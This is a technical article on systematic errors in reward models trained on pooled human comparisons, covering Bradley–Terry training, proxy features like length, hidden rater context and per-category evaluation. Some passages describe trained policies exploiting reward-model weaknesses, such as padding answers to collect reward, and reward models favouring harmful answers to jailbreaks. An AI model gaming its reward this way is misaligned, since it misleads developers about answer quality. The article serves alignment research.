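# Systematic errors in reward models trained on human preferences pooled across prompt categories

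## How a reward model is trained on pooled human comparisons

A reward model is a program that takes a request and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers of chat assistants train one on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The choices usually come from many kinds of request (medical questions, code, stories, small talk), and the developer fits a single model to all of them. Such a model can agree with people well on average and still make systematic errors on one kind of request, such as scoring long answers higher when people wanted short ones. An assistant trained on those scores may learn the same bias.

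### One comparison, and the pool it goes into

Suppose someone gives a language model the prompt "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and the model writes two answers. One warns in two sentences that ibuprofen can weaken many blood pressure drugs. The other has four confident paragraphs under headings but leaves out the warning. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or a user who votes, picks one.

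The answers differ in several features, which are properties such as length or correctness that one answer can have more of than another. The prompt belongs to the prompt category of medical questions, and a request for a Python function would belong to a different one. Pooled data are judgements from many prompts, raters or datasets that a developer has combined into one training set.

The largest recent human datasets of this kind released for language models come from NVIDIA, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which contains 40,476 pairs of answers. Of these pairs, 46% answer general prompts, 22% concern code, 20% are in languages other than English and 12% concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The prompts come from real conversations with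 chatbots, and 17 different language models wrote the answers. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. More than 6,400 raters took part. Those judging STEM prompts needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed work experience in software.

The instructions also varied by category. Raters of code had to consider whether an answer contained enough comments and followed established coding style, while raters of multilingual prompts had to mark down answers in the wrong language. So "better" was deliberately defined somewhat differently across the pool. Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data by keeping the three judgements per pair that agreed best, discarding pairs where even those three differed widely, and leaving ties out of training. This removes careless ratings and presumably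 also some comparisons on which careful raters disagree.

Developers also mix such datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, about 46,000 of them from two HelpSteer datasets. For some of the rest, the developers created the labels themselves. They gave a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, used its reply as the bad answer, and paired it with a good answer from a weaker model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combines HelpSteer3 with synthetic safety data and with votes from Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mix. The experiments in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) train on blends of human and AI labels, drawn from 155,577 Arena votes and the labels that Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced for the same pairs. It is unclear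 how closely the leading commercial models follow these recipes, and Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

The same dataset can contain judgements from a specialist following written guidelines and from an anonymous visitor clicking a vote button. The reward model typically receives only the prompt, the two answers and the label. Everything else that shaped the judgement, such as who made it and under what instructions, is hidden context.

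### From choices to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b for prompt x depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability, and a gap of zero gives one half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that developers produce the scores by taking an existing language model and replacing the part that predicts the next word with a layer that converts the model's final internal state into a single number.

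If the long ibuprofen answer scores 1.2 and the short one scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) = 0.69, the model predicts that 69% of raters will choose the long answer.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the answer that won each comparison and y⁻ for the one that lost, the loss to minimise is

L = −Σ log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)),

summed over all comparisons in the pool. A rater who chose the long answer contributes −log 0.69 = 0.37 to this sum, and a rater who chose the short one contributes −log 0.31 = 1.17. Each choice also pulls on the gap, with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to that choice. A vote for the long answer widens the gap with force 0.31. A vote for the short answer narrows it with force 0.69. If 69 of 100 raters chose the long answer, the two sides pull with 69 × 0.31 and 31 × 0.69,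 which are equal, and the gap stays at 0.8. The fitted probability has come to match the share of raters.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, in general, the loss is the average divergence between the true preference shares and the model's probabilities, up to constants, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can produce scores that match all the shares, minimising the loss recovers those shares. Otherwise, it gives the scores with the smallest average divergence, and a category with few pairs has little effect on where the errors fall.

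The label doesn't record the reason for the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this difficulty using a score that adds up features, each multiplied by a weight. A feature weight is how much a difference in one feature changes the probability that an answer wins, with other features held fixed. If the extra length of the long ibuprofen answer counts as one unit and its missing warning as one unit of lost correctness, weights of 1.0 on length and 0.2 on correctness give a gap of 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Weights of 2.0 and 1.2 also give 0.8. No number of votes on this one pair can distinguish these two sets of weights, though they imply very different treatment of other answers. Only other comparisons can, and in pooled data many of those come from other kinds of prompt. Length may even get its weight as a proxy feature, one that predicts choices only because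 it tends to accompany something raters care about, such as thoroughness. Since r takes the prompt as an input, a flexible enough model could weigh length differently for medical questions and for code, but whether it does depends on the data and the model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and warns that practice often violates them. A single number must capture everything about an answer's quality. Preferences must be transitive, so that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. It must also make no difference which rater made the judgement, which is a strong assumption for a pool of thousands of raters.

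Scores from this procedure have no fixed zero. Add 100 to the score of every answer to the ibuprofen prompt, and the two answers stand at 101.2 and 100.4. The gap is still 0.8, and so the probability and the loss are what they were. In symbols, for any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone,

(r(x,a) + c(x)) − (r(x,b) + c(x)) = r(x,a) − r(x,b).

A prompt offset is an amount added to the score of every answer to a given prompt. Because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, the offset can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and concludes that raw scores should not be read as absolute measures of quality, which matters when comparing categories.

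### From scores to a trained policy

The policy is the language model that a developer trains to produce high-scoring answers. The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-n choice, requires no such training. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

Even this simple step amplifies a bias in the scores. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to medical questions resemble the long ibuprofen answer, and that the reward model always ranks such answers first. If the model generates one answer per prompt, users see a long answer 30% of the time. If it generates four and users see the highest-scoring one, they see a long answer whenever at least one of the four is long, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76. With sixteen answers, the probability is above 99%.

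Reinforcement learning builds the preference into the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. Left alone, this can push the policy towards odd answers unlike any that raters ever judged, where the scores mean little. The standard remedy is a penalty on drift from the starting model. Training then maximises

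average of r(x,y) − β × average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the log ratio is about 3, and with β = 0.5 that answer loses 1.5 points.

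The policy that does best under this rule multiplies the starting model's odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β). With the gap of 0.8 in favour of the long ibuprofen answer and β = 0.5, the odds of the long answer rise about fivefold. With β = 0.1, they rise almost three-thousandfold. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how a modest error in the scores can have a large effect on the policy. A prompt offset, by contrast, cancels here as it does in best-of-n choice.

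Some developers omit the penalty on drift, as in *Nemotron-Cascade*. Its policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. The developers relied on a reward model with 72 billion parameters and took prompts from its training data, because unfamiliar prompts had led to unstable runs. Others do not collect human labels themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains its policy against a reward model published by another group, so any bias in that model passes to a policy whose developers did not see the raters' judgements being collected.

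Newer pipelines often replace the single-number scorer with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about the answers before scoring them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses one to compare each answer from the policy with a fixed answer from another company's model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) observes that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that generative reward models reduce these failures but still leave substantial ones.

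### Three standards of error

For the ibuprofen question, 69 of 100 raters chose the long answer, and the reward model predicted exactly that. The model is therefore right about the judgements the raters gave. The same raters might well have chosen the short answer with an hour to spare or a pharmacist to consult, and the model would be wrong about those better-informed judgements. It is also wrong about the facts, since ibuprofen does interact with many blood-pressure drugs.

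There is evidence that hurried judgements differ from careful ones. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark errors in model answers, and carefully annotated 300 examples per error type themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall grew when the answers had an assertive tone. The answers came from models that are now old, and the researchers' annotations are an imperfect substitute for expert ones, so the sizes of these effects may not generalise. Their direction is plausible, and a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still warns that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

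A reward model can learn the preferences of skilled raters and still misjudge which answers are correct. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on their code comparisons alone, it picked the correct program only 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Guessing would give 50%. They suggest this happened because their instructions had raters weigh comments and style as well as correctness, while the test counts only correctness. Lambert also points out that the winning answer in a comparison is only better than its rival, and both may be false.

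Developers sometimes act on this distinction. *Nemotron-Cascade* removed mathematics and competitive programming from its RLHF stage and used automatic checkers for them instead, after an early run that included mathematics prompts lowered the score on a mathematics test by 2%. RLHF raised the 8-billion-parameter models' scores by 18 to 20 points on ArenaHard, where another language model judges the overall quality of answers, but their scores fell by about 21 points on IFEval, which checks mechanically whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. The developers blame overlap between the training and test prompts, and a reward model that favoured qualities people like over strict obedience.

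From here on, "error" means disagreement with raters' judgements, unless the text names another standard. Raters' judgements are the default because they exist for every category, whereas a short story has no facts to check it against. A single contrary vote is weak evidence of error, because raters disagree with each other. The evidence would be stronger if 70 of 100 raters had chosen the short ibuprofen answer while the reward model still gave the long one a 69% chance of being preferred. If the model showed the same bias towards length across medical questions, that would be a category-level disagreement, which is a consistent difference between the reward model's preferences and raters' preferences within one prompt category.

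## When fitting two kinds of prompt together produces an error

A category-level disagreement can arise even if every vote in the training data is sincere. Two small calculations show how. In both, category A (requests for explanations, say) supplies 80% of the pairs and category B (quick factual questions) supplies 20%. The reward model is deliberately crude. Its only input is which answer is longer, so training can adjust only one number, the score gap between the longer and shorter answers.

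### Raters who want different things

Suppose that the answers in each pair differ in length and in nothing else that raters care about. The longer answer wins 70% of the time in A and 35% of the time in B. Over the whole pool it wins

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.63

of the comparisons. Bradley–Terry training settles on the gap that reproduces this share, ln(0.63/0.37) = 0.53. At that gap, an average pair from A still pulls upwards with force 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07, and an average pair from B pulls downwards with force 0.63 − 0.35 = 0.28. A pair from B pulls four times as hard, but there are four times as many pairs from A, and so the gap stays where it is.

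The model now scores the longer answer higher in both categories. In A it agrees with 70% of judgements, which is the most any model could achieve (the rater ceiling) because the raters themselves split 70 to 30. In B the ceiling is 65%, which a model would reach by preferring the shorter answer, but the pooled model agrees with only 35%. Overall accuracy is 63%, only six points below the best possible figure of 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 69%, so a developer who looked only at the total could easily blame the gap on noisy raters.

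This can happen even when B supplies most of the pairs. Raters in A favour long answers by a larger majority than raters in B favour short ones, so the longer answer wins most of the pooled comparisons whenever A supplies more than 43% of the pairs. Even if every rater in B chose the shorter answer, the longer one would still win 56% of the comparisons under the original 80/20 split, and the model would prefer the answer that all of B's raters rejected.

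### A proxy that stops working

Now suppose that raters in both categories care about correctness and not at all about length, and choose the more correct answer 80% of the time. The categories differ in how often the longer answer is the more correct one. In A this happens in 90% of pairs, perhaps because a fuller explanation leaves less out. In B it happens in only 30%, because the extra sentences tend to be padding or made up.

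The longer answer can win in two ways: it is more correct and the rater notices, or it is less correct and the rater slips. Its share of wins is therefore

- in A, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- in B, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

and 0.67 over the pool, which gives a score gap of 0.70. A model that sees only length matches 74% of judgements in A and 38% in B.

These numbers are almost the same as those from raters with different tastes. In both cases, long answers win about seven times in ten in A and a little over a third of the time in B, so the votes and word counts alone can't show which explanation is true. But the two explanations call for different remedies. If raters' weights differ, the model should keep using length and weigh it differently in B. It should stop using length and learn to recognise correctness if the problem is a failed proxy.

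### Asking raters about a counterfactual pair

A counterfactual pair can separate the two causes. Raters choose between an answer to a factual question and a longer version that is exactly as correct. If they dislike length in B, about 35% will pick the longer version, but if length was only a proxy, they will split evenly.

| | Raters' weights differ | A proxy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins in A | 70% | 74% |
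| Longer answer wins in B | 35% | 38% |
| Score gap in favour of the longer answer | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Longer answer wins in B when both are equally correct | 35% | 50% |

A hundred judgements are enough to tell 35% from 50%, since the standard error is about five percentage points. Writing the pair is harder, because padding an answer without adding information also makes it more tedious, and raters may be reacting to the tedium rather than the length. A useful second check is a pair of equally long answers, one of which contains a planted error. The more correct answer should win about 80% of the time if raters value correctness.

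This test needs raters. The reward model will score the stretched answer higher in either case, so its scores can show that it relies on length but not whether raters do too. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies changes that preserve meaning while a reward model is training, and records how far the score gap moves and how often the preferred answer flips. It then gives less weight to training pairs on which the model is most sensitive to such changes. That is sensible if the sensitivity comes from a failed proxy. But if raters in B really do want short answers, the same treatment could weaken a preference that the model ought to learn.

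### The prompt is an input

One objection is that real reward models read the prompt. A model that can tell an explanation from a factual question could learn a gap of +0.85 in A and −0.62 in B, and reach the full 69% when raters' weights differ.

Theory partly supports the objection. Pukdee and colleagues show that a flexible enough model recovers the raters' shares on each prompt for the comparisons that occur in the data. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) analyse neural networks that compute a score from an embedding, a numerical summary of a prompt and answer. They show that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward is smooth enough and training finds a good enough fit.

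Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that the type of task rarely contributes only a prompt offset, which the model could ignore. In their example, the ideal level of conciseness is higher for summaries than for creative writing. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose conciseness runs from 0 to 1, the score is minus the squared distance from the ideal, and the ideal is 0.8 for summaries and 0.3 for stories. An answer at 0.7 then beats an answer at 0.4 by 0.15 points as a summary and loses by 0.15 as a story. The model therefore needs an interaction between the task and conciseness, which a prompt offset cannot replace.

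The evidence is mixed on whether trained models learn such interactions. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) recomputed the score gaps of an open reward model with 8 billion parameters after replacing each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, which suggests that the answers alone accounted for most of the preference. The test is somewhat unfair, because it isn't clear what the right gap would be between, for example, two answers about ibuprofen when the prompt asks for a poem and both are useless.

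*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports something similar for mathematics. Deleting the question from the reward model's input made only a minor difference to how well it chose among several solutions, while pairing the solutions with the wrong question reduced its performance the most. The models can therefore do well on such a test without being shown the question. This doesn't prove that they disregard the task, because a worked solution often reveals much of the problem it solves.

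More recent models do respond to the prompt in some way. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared the average score that each model gave to the answers to a prompt with the average human rating of the same answers. Across prompts in NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58. It dropped to between −0.03 and 0.15 when every prompt was replaced with one fixed instruction. But these correlations use only each prompt's average, and part of the effect may be an offset that shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. Such an offset can't turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. In the study's six main reward models, between 34% and 64% of the variation in scores on the later HelpSteer2 data was between prompts, whereas the human ratings in that data had almost no variation between prompts.

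The most direct test of the objection is another experiment by Mao and colleagues. They took SHP, a public dataset of preferences, and added copies of half of its pairs with the winner and loser swapped. To each copy's prompt they added a sentence asking for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the new label correct, so the prompt contained the reason for the reversal. A 1-billion-parameter reward model trained in the ordinary way still learned a preference that depended mostly on the answers, and it tended to favour those that the original raters had rejected. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained on the original pairs alone.

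Their remedy estimates how much of each score gap would remain regardless of the prompt, and postpones training on pairs where that part is already large. This brought accuracy back to 51.6%. On 300,000 pairs from a mixed public dataset, the same method raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 72% to 82%. A 1-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and a larger one might well have used the appended sentence. The result still refutes the strong version of the objection, that putting the relevant information in the prompt is enough to make a model use it.

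### What keeps the error alive

The simplest explanation is a lack of data, though very little is needed if the developer has labelled the categories and length is the only feature. With ten pairs from B, the longer answer has roughly a one in ten chance of winning six or more, in which case the model learns the wrong preference. With a hundred pairs, the chance of learning the wrong preference is about one in a thousand. Partial pooling draws the estimate for a small category towards the pooled estimate, which reduces noise but keeps some of the pool's bias.

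The problem is harder for reward models, which must learn which prompts belong together and which of many features matter. Sun and colleagues contrast reward model training data with the public leaderboard on which users compare chatbots. There, 130 language models had taken part in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 each on average. In a typical training set for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison, so apart from that one vote, the model's score for the answer depends on its resemblance to others.

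Their bound on the error shows how slowly resemblance can pay off. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to

n^(−s/(s+d)),

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and s is larger when the true reward is smoother and more regular. With s = 4 and d = 100, a hundred times as much data lowers the bound by only about a sixth. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a reward model built on a good language model may learn much faster. But the guarantee alone gives little reason to expect that a narrow category, such as questions about drug interactions, will get its own weights from a few dozen pairs.

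More votes do not help if the relevant feature never varies. Suppose the two answers to each factual question in the pool are about equally long. The votes then contain no information about how much raters value length in B, so when the model later compares a long and a short answer to such a question, its preference will be based on the votes in A. The guarantee given by Pukdee and colleagues does not apply here because it covers only comparisons that occur in the data.

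Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested an extreme case on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one part of it, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other they chose the less harmful one, mostly on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The experiment used an augmented version with artificial labels for each pair under the opposite standard as well. It compared three reward model designs, all of which received the standard as an input. When each standard appeared in training only with its own kind of prompt, all three scored just under 55% on the opposite combinations, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the combinations in training. Two designs that kept the representation of the answers separate from the choice of standard improved on the basic one, but did not compensate for combinations that were missing altogether.

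Reliance on proxies is even harder to remove, because proxies can predict raters' choices well. If the reward model for the raters who care only about correctness can see the category as well as the length, it will prefer long answers for explanation requests and short answers for factual questions. Its accuracy rises from 38% to 62% in B and from 67% to 72% overall. The model now looks fixed by the usual measures, but it still uses length as a proxy for correctness.

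The model still cannot detect correctness. In the 30% of B pairs where the longer answer is the more correct one, it picks the shorter answer and agrees with only 20% of judgements. A model that could detect correctness would agree with 80% in every kind of pair. Giving the model some ability to check facts would reduce the problem but not remove it. As long as it checks them imperfectly, length remains useful evidence about which answer is right, and minimising the loss will generally leave some weight on length, however many votes of the same kind the developer collects.

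A second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measures how much worse reward models perform when such a correlation reverses. UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by AI, includes marks for truthfulness and for following instructions. The researchers defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, generated preference labels from that formula, and selected training sets in which the two marks were correlated to different degrees. They tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation, and on pairs where it was negative.

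| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column would not cause concern, but the right-hand column falls by almost seven points. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. Because the labels follow a formula and the reversal is artificial, this demonstrates the mechanism more than it estimates the size of the error in deployed models. The researchers also point out that unlimited data would in principle separate the two qualities here, since they diverge in some pairs even at a correlation of 0.9.

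One group of corrections targets features that predict preferences regardless of the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a second network to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer, and use its error to steer the reward model towards information that depends on the prompt. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. This method should help against a blanket preference for length. It is less clear that it would correct the model that prefers long explanations and short facts, because that model's use of length does depend on the prompt.

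### Votes with a hidden context

These difficulties can all arise even when the prompt shows its category. If the preference depends on hidden context, such as who the rater was, even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data must combine conflicting preferences into one score per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training combines them by a voting rule called the Borda count.

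Fix a prompt and a set of possible answers, and let P(a preferred to b) be the share of all raters, across every hidden context, who prefer a to b. The Borda count of an answer is its average share against the answers in the set:

Borda(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

By the theorem, a has a higher fitted score than b exactly when Borda(a) is higher than Borda(b). The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common, and a model that can give each answer any score.

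*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof for a single prompt, using the same balance of pulls as before. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted share of wins, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual average share, which is its Borda count. The predicted average rises with the answer's score, so the scores and the Borda counts must put the answers in the same order.

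That order is surprising in the following case. The prompt "How does a vaccine work?" has three answers, which are two sentences, a full paragraph and a technical page long. Laypeople make up 60% of the raters and rank the answers from shortest to longest, with the shortest first. The other 40% are nurses, who rank the paragraph first, the technical page second and the two sentences last.

The two-sentence answer gets 60% of the vote against each of the other two, so its average is 60%. The paragraph gets 40% against the two-sentence answer and 100% against the technical page, an average of 70%. The technical page gets 40% against the two-sentence answer and 0% against the paragraph, an average of 20%. Bradley–Terry training therefore ranks the paragraph first. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for the paragraph, 1.24 for the two-sentence answer and 0 for the technical page. These scores imply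 that 58% of raters prefer the paragraph to the two-sentence answer, but only 40% do.

A compromise that nobody dislikes may be a good answer to show users, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour such answers. But the ranking depends on which other answers are in the pool. For example, the two sentences would win if the technical page were removed. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the scores, which matters when language models produce many paraphrases of the same reply.

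The rule also doesn't account for how much an answer matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for university applicants, 80% of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. If mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 unit less useful to each high-income student and 20 units more useful to each low-income student, it raises average usefulness by 3.2 units, but an answer that omits it still wins 80% of comparisons. They prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

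This theorem concerns different raters judging answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't explain the errors in A and B. Explanations and factual questions are different prompts, and a model that could choose any scores would fit each one separately, so votes about one would not affect the scores of the other. If votes from A do distort the scores in B, the cause is that both depend on the same limited set of parameters, or that B has too little informative data. Halpern and colleagues describe how a limited set of parameters can cause errors even within one prompt. When scores can be chosen freely, an answer that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher score, but when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, that answer can get the lower one.

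A prompt sometimes partly reveals the context behind a preference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions and like detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model could learn to favour jargon in answers to questions worded this way. It would then predict the experts' preferences correctly but misjudge those of a patient who typed the same question, because the data would contain no patients' votes to correct it. Pools that combine annotators' judgements with votes from a public website may have the same weakness where the two groups contribute different kinds of prompt.

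HH-RLHF is another half-hidden case, since the type of prompt strongly hints at which standard the raters applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the dataset's two parts separately and together, without labeling which standard applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
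|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model keeps most of the helpfulness but also much of the vulnerability to jailbreaks. A jailbreak often disguises a harmful request as an ordinary one, so the hint that would normally show which standard applies is missing or misleading. A proposed correction has the model predict a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide when the hidden context matters. In one version, judging answers by the bottom of that range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. This method catches answers on which the two standards conflict and doesn't require a record of which standard applied.

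### What optimisation does to a small gap

A gap of 0.53 is modest and corresponds to a prediction that 63% of raters will choose the longer answer, but training can produce a policy that gives the longer answer almost every time. Under a drift penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds by e^(gap/β). If the starting model is equally likely to give a long or a short answer to a factual question, then β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the long answer by e^(0.53/0.1), or about 200. The policy then gives the long answer about 99.5% of the time, although only 35% of raters in B wanted it. With β = 0.5 it gives the long answer 74% of the time, and with β = 1 it does so 63% of the time, the same as the pooled share of votes.

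Optimisation would amplify the preferences in a correct reward model just as strongly. With the correct gap for B, −0.62, and β = 0.1, the policy would give the short answer about 99.8% of the time, and the 35% of raters who like long answers would hardly ever see one. The pooling error makes optimisation amplify the minority's preference in B instead of the majority's.

The usual test of a trained policy, which compares its answers with the starting model's, can miss this too. Half of the starting model's answers are already long, so if a tie between answers of equal length counts as half a win, the trained policy wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 60% of comparisons in A and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 42.5% in B. The overall win rate is 56.5%, so the developer sees an improvement even though training has made the answers to factual questions worse by the raters' standards.

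A proxy can also fail because optimisation changes the answers on which it was reliable. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has low error on test comparisons but leads to poor behaviour when a system optimises it. In A, the longer answer was more correct in 90% of pairs, but those pairs came from a model that had not yet been rewarded for length. A policy trained on the scores can get the same reward by padding its answers. The reward model that prefers short answers in B can fail in the same way, because it scores a short wrong answer as highly as a short right one.

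## Measuring agreement with raters category by category

The calculations above used the raters' true preferences in each category. A developer has to estimate those preferences from a limited number of votes, and often has only a benchmark whose labels did not come from raters.

### Accuracy, the rater ceiling and feature weights

The simplest measure is accuracy within a category, which is the share of judgements in which the reward model scores the rater's chosen answer higher. It needs only one vote per pair. But the same accuracy can be excellent in one category and poor in another, depending on how often raters agree with each other.

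Suppose that 70% of raters favour one answer in every pair. Two raters agree if both choose the favoured answer or both choose the other one, which happens with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

A model that always picks the answer most raters prefer matches 70% of individual judgements, which is the maximum for any model. A model with 62% accuracy is eight percentage points below this maximum, but it still matches a rater more often than a second rater would.

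The gap between accuracy and the ceiling is a fairer basis for comparing categories, but agreement between two raters doesn't determine the ceiling. Raters would also agree 58% of the time if they were unanimous on 16% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, and then even a perfect model would match only 58% of judgements. In general, if two raters agree with probability A, the ceiling lies between A and

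(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2,

and reaches the upper end when every pair is equally contested. Narrowing this range takes many votes on the same pairs.

The ceiling also depends on how the labels are made. If each label is the majority vote of three raters, a perfect model in the 70/30 category matches 78% of labels instead of 70%. Dropping the judgements that agree least with the others also makes raters look more consistent. On a scale where 1 means no noise, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at 0.48 when they counted every rater, and at 0.78 when they counted only the three ratings per answer that the dataset's creators had kept for agreeing best.

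Neither accuracy nor the gap shows the direction of the errors. If two reward models both pick the majority's answer in 80% of the 70/30 pairs, each has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. But one might make mistakes on pairs of every kind, while the other errs only by choosing longer answers that the majority rejected. Only the second would systematically push a policy towards long answers.

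Comparing feature weights distinguishes the two. A developer can fit an equation such as

log-odds of choosing a over b = w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in correctness)

once to the raters' choices in a category and once to the reward model's predicted probabilities for the same pairs. If w₁ is 0.2 for the raters and 0.9 for the model, the model overvalues length.

This comparison covers only the features that someone thought to measure, and it becomes unreliable when features usually occur together. It can't show whether raters value a feature or use it as a proxy, which requires counterfactual pairs. It also averages over the category, which can hide opposing preferences. Suppose that half of the medical prompts are quick dosage checks, where 70% of raters prefer the shorter answer, and half are requests for explanation, where 70% prefer the longer one. The raters' average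 weight on length is then zero, the same as that of a model that ignores length. The problem shows up instead in the model's accuracy, which is 50% against a ceiling of 70%.

### Sample size and the choice of categories

With accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 70% and a margin of ±5 points,

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 320.

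To estimate the difference in agreement with raters between two categories to within ±5 points, a developer needs about 645 pairs in each, because the errors in both estimates add to the error in the difference. Several pairs from one prompt give a less precise estimate than the same number from different prompts.

Comparing two models within one category takes fewer pairs, because both can judge the same pairs and only the pairs on which they differ affect the comparison. If two models of similar accuracy differ on 20% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough for a margin of ±5 points.

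These figures assume a single test. A developer who tests 20 categories at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent failure even if the model is equally good in all of them. The lowest-scoring category will also look worse than it is. With 100 pairs in each of 20 categories and a true accuracy of 70% throughout, the lowest score will typically be around 61%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests, increases the number of pairs needed in each category for a comparison from 645 to about 1,500. Alternatively, the developer can use the first results to identify possible failures and collect new pairs only for those categories.

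Broad categories need fewer pairs in total but can hide failures. A category as broad as the general prompts in HelpSteer3 could contain both the explanations and the factual questions from the earlier calculation, and its overall accuracy of 63% would hide the 35% accuracy on factual questions. Narrower categories would separate the two but may have too few pairs to measure accuracy reliably.

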